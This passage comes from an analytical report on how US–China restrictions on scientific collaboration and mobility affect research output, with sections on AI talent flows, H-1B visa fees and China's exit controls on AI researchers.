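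The top-journal result passes the test for earlier trends but depends on how one ranks journals. With a standard ranking from Scopus, the database the team used, the fall was only about 2% and could easily be due to chance. With the wider group of the top 10% of journals, it was about 5% and statistically significant. The direction of the effect is fairly secure because several measures of quality point the same way, but its size is probably nearer 5% than 10%.

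The team also contradicts itself about American scientists. In the discussion it writes that the policy "produced no winners" and reduced output in both countries, drawing on Jia and colleagues' work on American life scientists. In the conclusion it writes that American researchers with Chinese partners "do not appear to be affected". This presumably draws on the team's own comparison of American researchers, which appears as graphs in the 2024 version and is missing from the 2025 one. The evidence of American losses is stronger, since three other teams found them.

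### Why other studies found smaller losses

Flynn and colleagues also studied researchers in China and found no significant fall in their output, but they identified affected researchers differently, by the papers they had cited. They compared 5,983 researchers who had mostly cited American papers with 5,994 who had mostly cited British ones. Researchers can cite American work without ever meeting an American scientist, and the events of 2018 did not stop researchers in China from reading published papers.

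The studies also differ in the outcomes they measured. Flynn and colleagues found that researchers who relied on American work published 2.4% fewer papers than the others, a difference within the margin of error. The table in the study by Aghion and colleagues also implies a 2.4% fall in the number of papers, although their text describes it as around 1%. The studies agree on this measure. Aghion and colleagues found larger losses in citations and in papers published in the very best journals. Flynn and colleagues also weighted papers by the standing of the journal and still found almost no change, but their data end in 2019, only a year after the Initiative began. In the study by Aghion and colleagues, the loss of citations grew over time.

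Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China shifted away from citing American work by about 6.5%. In percentage points, the shift was more than twice as large for recent papers among the most cited 1% in their field. American scientists cited Chinese work as much as before. A Chinese scientist who stops following the newest American results may keep publishing at the same rate for some years, so a count of papers up to 2019 could have missed the damage.

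Moxin Li and Yang Wang compared co-authors in much the same way as Aghion and colleagues but found a considerably smaller loss. Aghion and colleagues attribute the difference to how Li and Wang matched researchers on their output just before 2018. They give an example in which some scientists publish one paper every year and others publish one in half of all years. Matching the two groups on having published every year before 2018 selects members of the second group who happened to be on a lucky run, and their output then falls back to half a paper a year on average. As a result, the first group seems to have gained from the restrictions even if the restrictions did nothing, and a real loss would look smaller than it was.

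The criticism is sound, but we can't tell from it how much Li and Wang's result would change. Li and Wang also counted anyone with a single American co-author as affected, and such people had less to lose when ties were cut. When Aghion and colleagues tried a similarly loose definition, they found that citations fell by about 4%.

### The boycott after the First World War

The First World War caused a much more severe break, in which scientists also lost much of their access to each other's work. Scientists in Allied countries, including Britain and France, largely lost contact with colleagues in Germany and the other Central Powers. After the war, the Allies kept Central scientists out of international conferences and organisations. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger used this break to measure how much scientists depend on research from abroad.

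Good scientists tend to cite good research, so the researchers couldn't tell from citations alone whether reading the best papers made scientists productive or whether productive scientists simply read the best papers. In a column for VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their work, they give the example of the physicists who developed quantum theory in the 1920s and 1930s and mostly cited each other. The war, however, changed access to research for reasons unrelated to any one scientist's talent.

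Iaria and colleagues found that after 1914, scientists cited recent foreign work less often and the titles of papers from different countries became less alike, both signs that less knowledge was crossing borders. Scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad fell behind those who had relied on leading research from home, introducing fewer new scientific terms. Fewer of their new terms later appeared in patents, which suggests that technology suffered along with basic science.

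Iaria and colleagues also found that access to the very best work mattered most. Output fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%. The most productive scientists lost the most output in absolute terms. Aghion and colleagues found the same in China a century later.

The boycott is good evidence that isolation reduces output, but it overstates the effect of modern mobility restrictions. In 1916 a chemist in Berlin could struggle to get a British journal, whereas Chinese researchers after 2018 lost collaborators but kept access to published papers. Because the comparison is between one kind of scientist and another, it also does not show whether the Allied or the Central countries lost a larger share of their science. A government therefore cannot use it to judge whether a boycott would improve its relative position.

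### How much did China lose overall?

Aghion and colleagues estimate that their affected group lost about 92,000 citations a year, or 1.4% of the 6.64 million that all Chinese research received in 2017. Citations to Chinese work had been growing by about 310,000 a year since 2013, so the loss equaled less than four months of growth. These comparisons slightly overstate the loss, because the team counted a paper's citations once for each affected author but divided them among countries in the national total.

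The group is only a small part of Chinese science, however. It leaves out researchers who worked with Americans only a little and those who worked with both Americans and Europeans. The latter had stronger records on average than the people in the study. The team therefore made a rough estimate for the whole country. It took the fall in the American share of authorship on all Chinese work, weighted by citations, and multiplied it by the ratio of total to direct losses in the affected group.

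| Estimated loss to all Chinese research | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Papers in top journals | about 6% | about 20% |
| All papers | no estimate | 4.1% |

The results for the affected group did not change between the versions, but the estimate of how much American collaboration China had lost did. In 2024 the team put the loss at 1.7% of Chinese citations. In 2025 it reported that the American share had fallen from 7% in 2017 to 4% in 2021, while the European share had stayed at 4%. Multiplying the three-point drop by 3.4 gives the new figure of 10.2%.

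The calculation attributes the whole fall in American collaboration to American policy. The steady European share gives some support to this, since the pandemic hit European partnerships too. But Chinese science was growing quickly, and Americans may have had less spare capacity than Europeans to take on more partners, so the American share could have fallen without the policy. The calculation also assumes that losing an American partner hurts an occasional collaborator in the same proportion as one who built a career on such partnerships.

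Even if both assumptions are right, the margin of error on the fall in top-journal papers allows a total loss of anywhere from about one to seven times the direct loss, so the 20% estimate could be as low as 5% or as high as 35%. For citations, 1.4% is a reasonable minimum if one accepts the study's main result. The 10.2% figure, which would equal about two years of growth, is closer to a guess. China's output of top papers kept rising throughout, and by the time of the study it exceeded that of the United States.

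### The relative-loss test

Aghion and colleagues think China probably lost more than the United States. They argue that the loss per affected scientist was similar in both countries, but China had more affected scientists. In 2018, 146,000 researchers in China had worked with Americans, and 99,000 in the United States had worked with Chinese partners. About half of China's top-journal papers had an author who had worked in the United States, compared with a third of American top-journal papers that had an author who had worked in China.

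This argument made more sense when the estimated Chinese loss was 13%. Jia and colleagues estimated that citations fell about 10% for American life scientists with Chinese co-authors. The corrected Chinese estimate is 6%, so affected scientists in China lost less on average than those in the United States, and this difference can cancel out China's greater exposure.

In a rough calculation, if a third of American research is exposed to the loss of ties and its output falls 10%, total American output falls 3.3%. If half of Chinese research is exposed and its output falls 6%, total Chinese output falls 3.0%. The ratio of American to Chinese output then falls by about 0.3%.

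| Assumption | American loss | Chinese loss | Ratio of American to Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% per exposed American scientist, 6% per Chinese | 3.3% | 3.0% | Falls by less than 1% |
| Same, with the 2024 headline of 13% for China | 3.3% | 6.5% | Rises by about 3% |
| Corrected figures, plus wider American losses | 4.7% | 3.0% | Falls by about 2% |
| The 2025 national estimate for China | 3.3% | 10.2% | Rises by about 8% |

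The "wider American losses" row draws on Flynn and colleagues, who found that scientists in the United States with Chinese names published about 8% fewer papers, whether or not they had ties to China. They made up about 17% of the researchers in that study, which adds roughly 1.4 percentage points to the American loss. Some of them also had Chinese co-authors, so the row counts part of the loss twice. It leaves out students who went to other countries and scientists who moved to China. Including them would increase both the American loss and China's output.

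The last row favours restriction most, but the comparison is unfair. It scales up China's direct loss to allow for knock-on effects among everyone who worked with Americans, and makes no similar adjustment for the United States. Both countries lost the same joint papers, and an American laboratory that lost its Chinese partners may also have lost more work than those partners contributed.

All four rows rest on these assumptions:

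- Every exposed paper loses as much as the average affected scientist does, although many of the exposed papers involve only a distant connection.
- The result for American life scientists holds in other fields. Aghion and colleagues found very little effect on Chinese researchers in medicine, so in that field the United States may have lost more, while the opposite could be true in materials science.
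- The pandemic did not cause the American loss. If it caused a third of it, the American loss in the first row would be about 2.2%, and the ratio would rise by just under 1%.
- Citations and top-journal papers are a fair measure of what a government cares about.

The two countries lost about the same share according to the corrected figures, and small changes in the assumptions determine which one lost less. The evidence does not show that the restrictions gave the United States a clear relative gain in science.

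### What this means for AI

These studies offer little direct evidence about AI. Their data end in 2021 at the latest, two years before DeepSeek was founded. Aghion and colleagues include computer science among their 16 fields, but a count of top-journal papers largely misses the conferences where AI researchers present much of their best work. People therefore tend to argue from the example of DeepSeek, whose models surprised many Americans.

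More than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had some American experience, according to the first edition of Johnston and Zegart's Hoover Institution study, published in 2025.

American training may still have helped DeepSeek indirectly. The professors who taught its staff may have studied abroad, as many Chinese scientists of their generation did, and passed on what they learned. American restrictions may also have helped the company by persuading talented students to stay in China. Flynn and colleagues found no rise in doctoral enrolment at Chinese universities up to 2019, which counts against that explanation for the early years, but DeepSeek did most of its hiring later.

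The gap between Chinese and American models does not show whether cutting ties slowed Chinese research either. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. But since October 2022 the United States has also restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and the largest American companies have spent far more on data centres than their Chinese rivals. If the gap is six months, chips and money might account for all of it, or for four months, with lost contact between researchers adding two. They might also have put China eight months behind, with students and scientists whom America turned away helping it recover two.

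Isolating the effect of mobility would require comparing Chinese laboratories that had similar chips and budgets but lost different amounts of contact with American researchers. Aghion and colleagues could make that kind of comparison because there were public records of 41,000 academics' collaborators and work. AI companies publish much less of this information and rarely disclose how much computing power they use.

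## What do American limits on entry do to the AI workforce?

American entry restrictions have not yet driven many leading Chinese AI researchers out of the United States. Fewer may be arriving, but China's own AI industry has grown so fast that nobody can say how much of any decline comes from American rules. The best evidence on the cost of such limits comes from the earlier shortage of skilled-worker visas in the 2000s and the immigration quotas of the 1920s.

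### The rules in late 2026

A foreign researcher who earns a science or engineering degree in the United States can work there on her student visa for up to three years after graduating, under a programme called Optional Practical Training. To stay longer, she usually needs an H-1B, a visa for skilled workers that her employer has to request. Companies compete for 85,000 new H-1B places a year, including 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities, and a lottery decides when there are too many applicants. Universities and non-profit research organisations can hire outside this cap.

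In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they hired from abroad. Fees had usually been between $2,000 and $5,000 (Singh 2026, *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year*). In June 2026 a federal judge ruled the charge illegal and stopped the government from collecting it. An appeals court refused in July to suspend that ruling (Raymond 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

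Trump nevertheless extended the charge in September 2026 through the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026). The extension runs to 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). When he extended it, the government could not collect the charge, and two appeals were undecided.

The government has also tried another legal route, with a rule that the Department of Homeland Security proposed in August. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge employers $103,265 for every H-1B petition under the cap to help pay for the immigration system. The fee would affect more AI researchers than the 2025 charge, which applied to workers hired outside the United States, as Bloomberg News' *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026) explains. If a Chinese student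 finished a doctorate at Stanford and joined a nearby start-up, her employer would have avoided the 2025 charge but would have to pay the new fee. The rule was still a proposal on 28 September, when Stan (2026) wrote *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.

The department expects the fee to raise about $8.8 billion a year, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Homeland Security proposes H-1B fee* (2026). This is 85,000 places multiplied by $103,265, so the estimate holds only if employers fill every place at the new price. Spread over a first three-year visa, the fee comes to about $34,000 a year, which is 7% of a researcher's salary at $500,000 but 23% at $150,000. The largest AI companies could easily pay, and universities would be exempt, so the burden would fall mostly on start-ups and on companies hiring junior staff.

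Student visa policy has been less consistent. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Three months later Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students could come, more than twice the number already in the country. By then the State Department had ordered consulates to examine what student applicants post online, and in December 2025 it extended these checks to H-1B applicants.

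Some government sites are closed to Chinese researchers whatever visa they hold. In its defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories, unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. In September 2025 NASA barred Chinese nationals on American visas from its buildings and networks.

| Measure | Whom it affects | Position |
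|---|---|---|
| $100,000 H-1B charge | Workers hired from abroad | Extended to September 2027, but a court order blocked collection as of September 2026 |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | All company requests under the cap | Proposed in August 2026 and not final by late September |
| Proclamation 10043 | Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain military-linked ties | In force since 2020 |
| Checks on social media accounts | Student and H-1B applicants | In force since 2025 |
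| Limits on work after graduation | Foreign graduates on student visas | Government announced plans for a new rule in 2025 |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | Citizens of four countries | In force since April 2025, with waivers |
| NASA sites and networks | Chinese nationals on American visas | Imposed in September 2025 |

### Where leading AI researchers train and work

The newest figures come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (September 2026). They define elite researchers as people with a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference and treat the country where someone earned their first degree as their country of origin. The conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced the careers of 10,280 of those authors using the histories that authors enter on the conference's submission site.

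| Leading AI researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |

China now employs more of these researchers than the United States does, mainly because it produces more of them and keeps a larger share. The United States depends far more on foreigners, meaning people who took their first degree elsewhere. Only 13% of the researchers took their first degree in the United States, and 89% of those stayed to work. This homegrown group fills about a third of the elite posts in the country.

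People with Chinese first degrees made up 38% of elite researchers working in the United States in 2022 and about 42% in 2025, which makes them a larger group than people with American first degrees. Ma and Yang take the rise as a sign that the country still attracts Chinese talent. It is a weaker sign than it seems, because the share of the world's elite researchers working in the United States fell from 46% to 34% over the same period. Chinese-origin researchers in the United States lost ground to researchers in China, falling from about 17% of all elite researchers to about 14%, but everyone else working in the United States fell faster, from about 29% to 20%.

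These shares do not mean that the number of Chinese researchers in the United States fell. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and four times as many in 2025, so most groups grew. The expansion also means that authors in 2025 were less exceptional than those in 2019, and much of the Chinese rise may come from universities that used to submit few papers.

Other counts differ because they cover different people. *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes several of them. The Economist found that 51% of 2025 NeurIPS authors had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019 but six points below Ma and Yang's figure. Digital Science, a research data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a much wider group than one conference's authors. Such a count is a poor guide to quality and probably leaves out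 anyone who joins a company and stops publishing.

Company rosters may be closer to what governments care about. The Economist also found that 15% of the people credited on GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, had at least one degree from a Chinese university. That is far below the 42% at NeurIPS, even though the test is looser and counts people with only a master's degree from China. According to a leaked list, half of the first staff at Meta's Superintelligence Lab were Chinese. The two rosters probably list different kinds of staff, since a large model's credits can include people who work on products and safety, while Meta was recruiting a small group of star researchers. American dependence on Chinese researchers is therefore probably greatest in small research teams.

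### The 30-to-1 ratio

In October 2026 the New York Times reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had made the opposite move. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) carries the article, and IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) repeats the figure as one researcher moving from the United States to China. Readers could easily take this to mean that 30 Chinese researchers arrive in America for each one who goes home.

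The ratio, which comes from Ma and Yang, compares at a single moment the number of researchers with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States and the number with American first degrees who work in China. Someone who studied at Tsinghua University, earned a doctorate in Pittsburgh and returned to Beijing is in neither group, because she has a Chinese first degree and works in China. The ratio therefore leaves out most return migration. It does, however, count a student from Shanghai who took a bachelor's degree in California and then went home as an American who moved to China.

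The shares above imply about 1,500 Chinese-origin researchers in the American group, so the other group must contain only about 50 people. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1, but that edition used a much smaller sample, and its figure may be based on a handful of Americans. The fall from 46 to 30 is therefore too uncertain to show that flows are becoming more balanced. Still, the ratio shows that China recruits very few American-educated researchers, even though it has introduced a visa for scientists and generous grants over the past two years.

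Ma and Yang's "brain gain" figures need similar care. They report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. The gain appears to be the number of researchers who work in the country minus the number who took their first degrees there, whenever they moved. Of the 10,280 researchers in the sample, 34% work in the United States and 13% took their first degrees there, a difference of about 2,160 people. Many of the researchers counted in the gain may have arrived fifteen years ago.

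### Who stays and who arrives

Sheehan and Zhuang followed individuals, which is a better way to measure return. By 2025, 13 of the 100 researchers in their group had left American institutions. Ten had joined Chinese institutions and three had gone elsewhere. The 87 who stayed include 41 people in companies and 40 professors. The true number may be a little lower, because Sheehan and Zhuang classified employers by headquarters, so a researcher at an American company's laboratory in Beijing could count as having stayed.

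Of those who went back, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large Chinese technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight Kimi models.

Arrivals may have fallen much more than departures have risen. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017. This figure and the Carnegie figures can both be right, because the Carnegie figures describe people in the country and this one describes people coming in. Suppose a country has 1,000 foreign researchers, gains 100 a year and loses 50. If arrivals drop by 89%, to 11, it has a net loss of 39 a year, and its foreign workforce takes more than two years to shrink by a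 tenth.

The effect on professors is also hard to judge from a single snapshot. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (Wang, 2024) examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 American universities, identified by public information or surname. Ninety per cent had American doctorates, and about half had been appointed since 2018. Wang infers that tensions with China have made it harder to keep professors in the middle and later stages of their careers.

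The data do not support that inference well. Going by appointment dates, the number of professors in the sample grows by about 10% a year. A group growing at that rate doubles in a little over seven years, so about half its members will always have been hired within that time, even if nobody ever leaves. Computer science departments were also hiring heavily to meet demand, and nearly half of the professors in the sample appointed in 2024 work on AI. Showing losses would require a list of the professors from 2017 and a record of where each is now.

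| Source | Whom it counts as an AI researcher | How it identifies Chinese researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment | Authors of papers at NeurIPS 2025 with traceable careers | First degree from a Chinese university |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | Authors in a sample of 175 papers at NeurIPS 2019 | First degree from a Chinese university |
| Digital Science, in 凤凰网 | Active AI researchers | Counts everyone in China, whatever their origin |
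| Wang | Computer science professors who publish mostly on AI | Chinese descent, from public information or surname |

Ma and Yang write that more Chinese researchers stay at home because Chinese AI companies offer more jobs and because American visa rules have made it harder to leave, especially for graduate students in science. They do not separate the effects of the two. Stan mentions that Chinese AI and chip firms are also giving employees company shares to keep them, so Chinese researchers would probably have become more likely to stay even under the 2015 visa rules.

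The effect may differ by seniority. Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that founders and elite researchers can still cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers may find it harder. Data on conference authors are poorly suited to measuring that loss, because conferences select for researchers who have succeeded.

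### What a country gives up by refusing a student

When a country refuses entry to a researcher, it loses the work she would have done there. For students, the loss extends beyond their time in a degree program, because most stay after graduating. Shvadron et al. found that only about a quarter of American-trained scientists eventually leave, and Simon reports that 83% of Chinese doctoral graduates were still in the country after several years.

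Suppose the United States turns away 100 Chinese students who would have earned doctorates there. About 83 of them would have stayed after graduating, and about 17 would have returned to China. If all 100 stay in China instead, the ban leaves China worse off only if an American-trained scientist is worth at least about six home-trained ones (100 divided by 17). If half of the rejected students go to Britain, Canada or Australia, that number falls to about three.

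Even three to one seems too high for an ordinary researcher, given how good China's universities have become. It might be too low for someone like Yang, since a founder can raise the output of hundreds of colleagues. A ban on students therefore makes more sense if a few returnees account for most of what China gains, and if consular officers can't identify them when they apply at 22, since otherwise officers could turn away only those few.

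### When H-1B visas ran short

Companies that cannot bring a researcher to America may employ her abroad. Britta Glennon tested this in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* by matching visa records with official surveys of American multinational companies and their foreign subsidiaries.

Glennon first studied the 2004 fiscal year, when a temporary increase in the H-1B cap expired and the limit fell from 195,000 to 65,000. She compared companies that had relied heavily on the visas with companies that had not, before and after the cut. The weakness of this difference-in-differences design is that heavy users, many of them technology firms, might have expanded abroad anyway. To address this, she also used the 2008 and 2009 fiscal years, when requests exceeded the supply of visas within days and the government held lotteries. The lotteries were random, so a company's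 expansion plans could not explain the result.

Using two methods, Glennon found that companies short of visas hired more people abroad. Multinationals added an estimated 0.4 foreign jobs for every visa the government refused, and the most international firms added about 0.9. The effect was strongest in companies that do a lot of research. The new jobs were concentrated in Canada, which admits skilled workers more easily, and in India and China, where many of the rejected applicants came from.

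By the relative-loss test, where rejected workers go matters as much as how many go. If an AI company moves a rejected engineer to Toronto, the United States loses the taxes she would have paid and the colleagues she would have helped, but China gains nothing. If the company hires her in Beijing, it builds up China's workforce. Glennon's data come from years when American technology companies were expanding in China. An AI company would now be more likely to choose London or Toronto because of legal limits on sharing technology with China, so her estimate probably overstates the share of today's work that would go to China.

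Multinationals also have the most places to send people. A start-up with twenty staff has no foreign office and may leave the post empty, which would not appear in Glennon's results. The proposed fee would be hardest on start-ups, so its main harm could be to prevent research rather than move it abroad.

### The quotas of the 1920s

In 1921 and 1924 Congress set national quotas on immigration, mainly to reduce the number of poor migrants from eastern and southern Europe. The 1924 law exempted established university professors, but scientists stopped coming anyway, as Petra Moser and Shmuel San show in *Immigration, Science, and Invention* (2020).

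Moser and San collected the birthplaces, arrival dates and careers of more than 80,000 American scientists from biographical directories. Arrivals from eastern and southern Europe fell sharply after 1924. Using arrivals from northern and western Europe, which had generous quotas, as a comparison, Moser and San estimate that American science lost about 1,165 scientists from the restricted countries by the mid-1950s, or nearly 40 a year. Young people made up much of the missing group, and an exemption for professors could not help those who had not yet become professors.

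To measure the effect on invention, they used a clustering algorithm to sort scientists into research fields by the topics they worked on. They then compared fields where scientists from eastern and southern Europe had been active before the quotas with other fields where Americans were inventing. After the quotas, patenting by American scientists in the affected fields fell by roughly two thirds relative to the others, and the gap lasted into the 1960s. Patenting also fell by roughly half at companies that had employed immigrants from those countries.

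This result is consistent with the evidence on German chemists. American inventors entered fields that gained émigrés and patented more in them, and they patented less in fields that lost immigrants. Neither pattern fits the idea that foreign scientists mainly displace native ones. Still, two thirds is a very large effect for about 40 missing scientists a year, and some of it may have arisen because immigrants had clustered in fields that were about to decline for other reasons. The comparison also spans a depression and a world war, which affected some industries more than others.

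The quotas resemble the present H-1B proposals more than they first appear to, because both exempt universities. But a refusal in 1930 cut off more contact than one does today, because researchers could not join an American laboratory by video call. The quotas also shut out whole nations for forty years, whereas a fee lets in anyone whose employer will pay it.

### The case for limits

Foreign workers can hold down the pay of Americans who do the same job. In *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the U.S.*, John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales model the American economy during the technology boom of the 1990s. They estimate that without immigration the wages of American computer scientists would have been 2.6% to 5.1% higher in 2001, and that 6.1% to 10.8% more Americans would have worked in the field. Those computer scientists have reason to object, even though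 the same model shows gains for consumers and for workers whose skills complement those of programmers.

The lotteries also yield evidence against the visas. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen studied the 2006 and 2007 lotteries in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*. Companies that won an extra visa did not grow much, because the new worker largely took the place of someone else the company would have employed. The researchers found no significant increase in patents. Profits seemed to rise and average pay seemed to fall.

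This finding conflicts with the claim that the country loses an innovator with every refused visa, but it may be weak evidence about AI laboratories. The H-1B programme covers many ordinary computing jobs, and an average across them can hide the large effect of a few researchers. The leading AI companies are short of people who can run very large experiments, and an American graduate cannot replace such a person within a year. The argument about displacement is much stronger for entry-level programming jobs.

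Supporters of the fee can also argue that it sorts applicants better than a lottery does. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) reports that registrations by large IT outsourcing firms fell by 92%. Kulkarni (2026), in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year*, describes the fee as a way to protect American jobs and keep the programme for highly skilled people. If outsourcing firms drop out, an AI company has a better chance of getting a visa for a particular researcher. Part of the fall may be due to the government's December 2025 decision to weight the lottery towards better-paid jobs. That rule could deliver much of the same benefit without charging start-ups $100,000.

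Security is the other main argument for limiting entry, and the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample show that it has substance. Some people trained at American universities now run or advise Chinese competitors. In principle, entry restrictions also avoid casting suspicion on scientists already in the country, as investigations do. In practice, students who had never studied in China also turned away from American universities after 2016, so limits on some people can discourage others.

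The strongest argument for limits may be that the exodus critics predicted has not happened among leading Chinese researchers. After eight years of visa delays, investigations and hostile speeches, 87 of 100 had stayed. A government could reasonably conclude that it can tighten the rules without losing the people it already has.

But those 87 had entered before 2019, and many now have tenure, families or permanent residence, so a fee on new visas barely affects them. The limits affect people who are still choosing where to study. Experts quoted by IANS caution that most researchers in the 2025 data made that choice before the recent visa rules and cuts to research funding. A student who decided in 2026 against an American doctorate would have finished it around 2031, so her absence would not begin to reduce the number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States until then.

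## What have China's exit controls on AI researchers done so far?

Since early 2025 the Chinese government has gone from advising its AI leaders to avoid the United States to requiring some of them to ask permission before any trip abroad. It has also published rules that can keep engineers in the country, but the strictest controls are unpublished and known only from anonymous sources. The clearest result so far is one case, in which Beijing made Meta give up the start-up Manus and barred its founders from leaving China. Nobody has yet measured the controls' effect on Chinese research.

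| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Advice to AI leaders to avoid the United States and its allies | Anonymous sources |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek's parent company holds staff passports | Anonymous sources |
| 27 April 2026 | Order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus | Published notice |
| May 2026 | Leading AI staff at private firms need approval to travel | Anonymous sources |
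| 1 July 2026 | Outbound investment rules take effect | Published regulation |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology export rules take effect | Published regulation |
| September 2026 | Some spouses and children also need approval | Anonymous sources |
| October 2026 | Export controls proposed for 23 AI technologies | Published draft |

For the measures that rest on anonymous sources, the table gives the month of the news report. The practice may have started earlier.

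### Travel advice and held passports in 2025

China has long restricted travel by scientists in sensitive fields and by executives of state-owned companies. On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were also telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. The newspaper's sources said that executives should visit America or its allies only if absolutely necessary (Timsina, 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*). Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, what they had done and whom they had met. Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province gave these warnings, but there was no official ban, according to GZERO Media.

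The Journal reported that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and that the founder of another large AI start-up cancelled a visit to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. Only the cancelled visit is clearly the result of official pressure, since Liang may have had other reasons to decline. The cancellation also suggests that the pressure began before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025.

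Later accounts disagree about when DeepSeek's staff lost their passports and who took them. The technology news site The Information first reported the story in March 2025, and Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* describes other outlets repeating it on March 22. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, from May 2026, puts the episode in March "earlier this year". The March 2026 date is a mistake, because the same article places the episode shortly after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, which came out in January 2025.

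The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key research staff so that they could not leave the country without approval (summarized by NDTV). Asia Business Daily attributes the restriction to the government in one sentence and to High-Flyer in another. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, it is unclear whether High-Flyer acted on its own or under orders.

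Who held the passports matters legally. Song and Guan (2026) explain the difference for public officials in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, the English edition of their commentary on the new exit rules. An employer that keeps an official's passport is following an internal procedure, whereas border officers enforce a ban only after a government authority has formally imposed it and notified them. If the same holds at private firms, DeepSeek's engineers were under no legal ban and had no official decision to appeal, but they still could not travel abroad without their passports.

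### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for users. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 the company became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it for $2 billion that December.

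On 27 April 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to cancel it. Its one-line statement did not name Meta (Chan, Leung and Chan (2026), in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). The sale had closed four months earlier and Meta had already absorbed the business, as the law firm O'Melveny explains in *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026), although many news stories describe Beijing as blocking a planned deal. China also stopped Manus's two founders from leaving the country.

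Meta had begun to comply by June. It cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase out the product, while the founders tried to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, half of what Meta had paid (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August, Manus warned some users that it would delete the data they had created since the sale. By early September, Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode (2026, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*).

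The office that reviews foreign investment in China for security risks issued the Manus order (CGTN, *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation*, 2026), even though Manus was by then based in Singapore. Beijing's control over the founders' travel probably gave the order much of its force, since a buyer gains little from an AI start-up whose leaders cannot travel. Beijing kept Meta from acquiring the team, but none of the accounts describes the company moving back to China, so it is unclear what China's own AI industry gained.

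China barred the Manus founders from leaving before its new exit rules took effect. An older law, posted by the Guizhou government (2019), already let government departments stop anyone whose departure might endanger "national security or interests". That clause probably covered the founders, and it could cover almost any leading AI researcher.

### Approvals for staff and their families

The travel approvals that Bloomberg reported in May 2026 apply to founders, researchers and executives whose advanced AI work the state considers strategically important. Nusca notes that nobody outside the government knows whether officials choose them by seniority, role or something else. The Next Web adds that some companies collect passports, sometimes presenting this as company policy and sometimes as official guidance. It suggests that the controls could expand to several thousand people but cites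 no source for that number.

Bloomberg's second report, on 28 September, said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips, according to the Taiwanese news article *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). Approval is still possible, and it is unclear whether the requirement applies to every restricted person's family. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), two of Bloomberg's sources said that officials had told several specialists about the requirement, and the government plans to lengthen the list.

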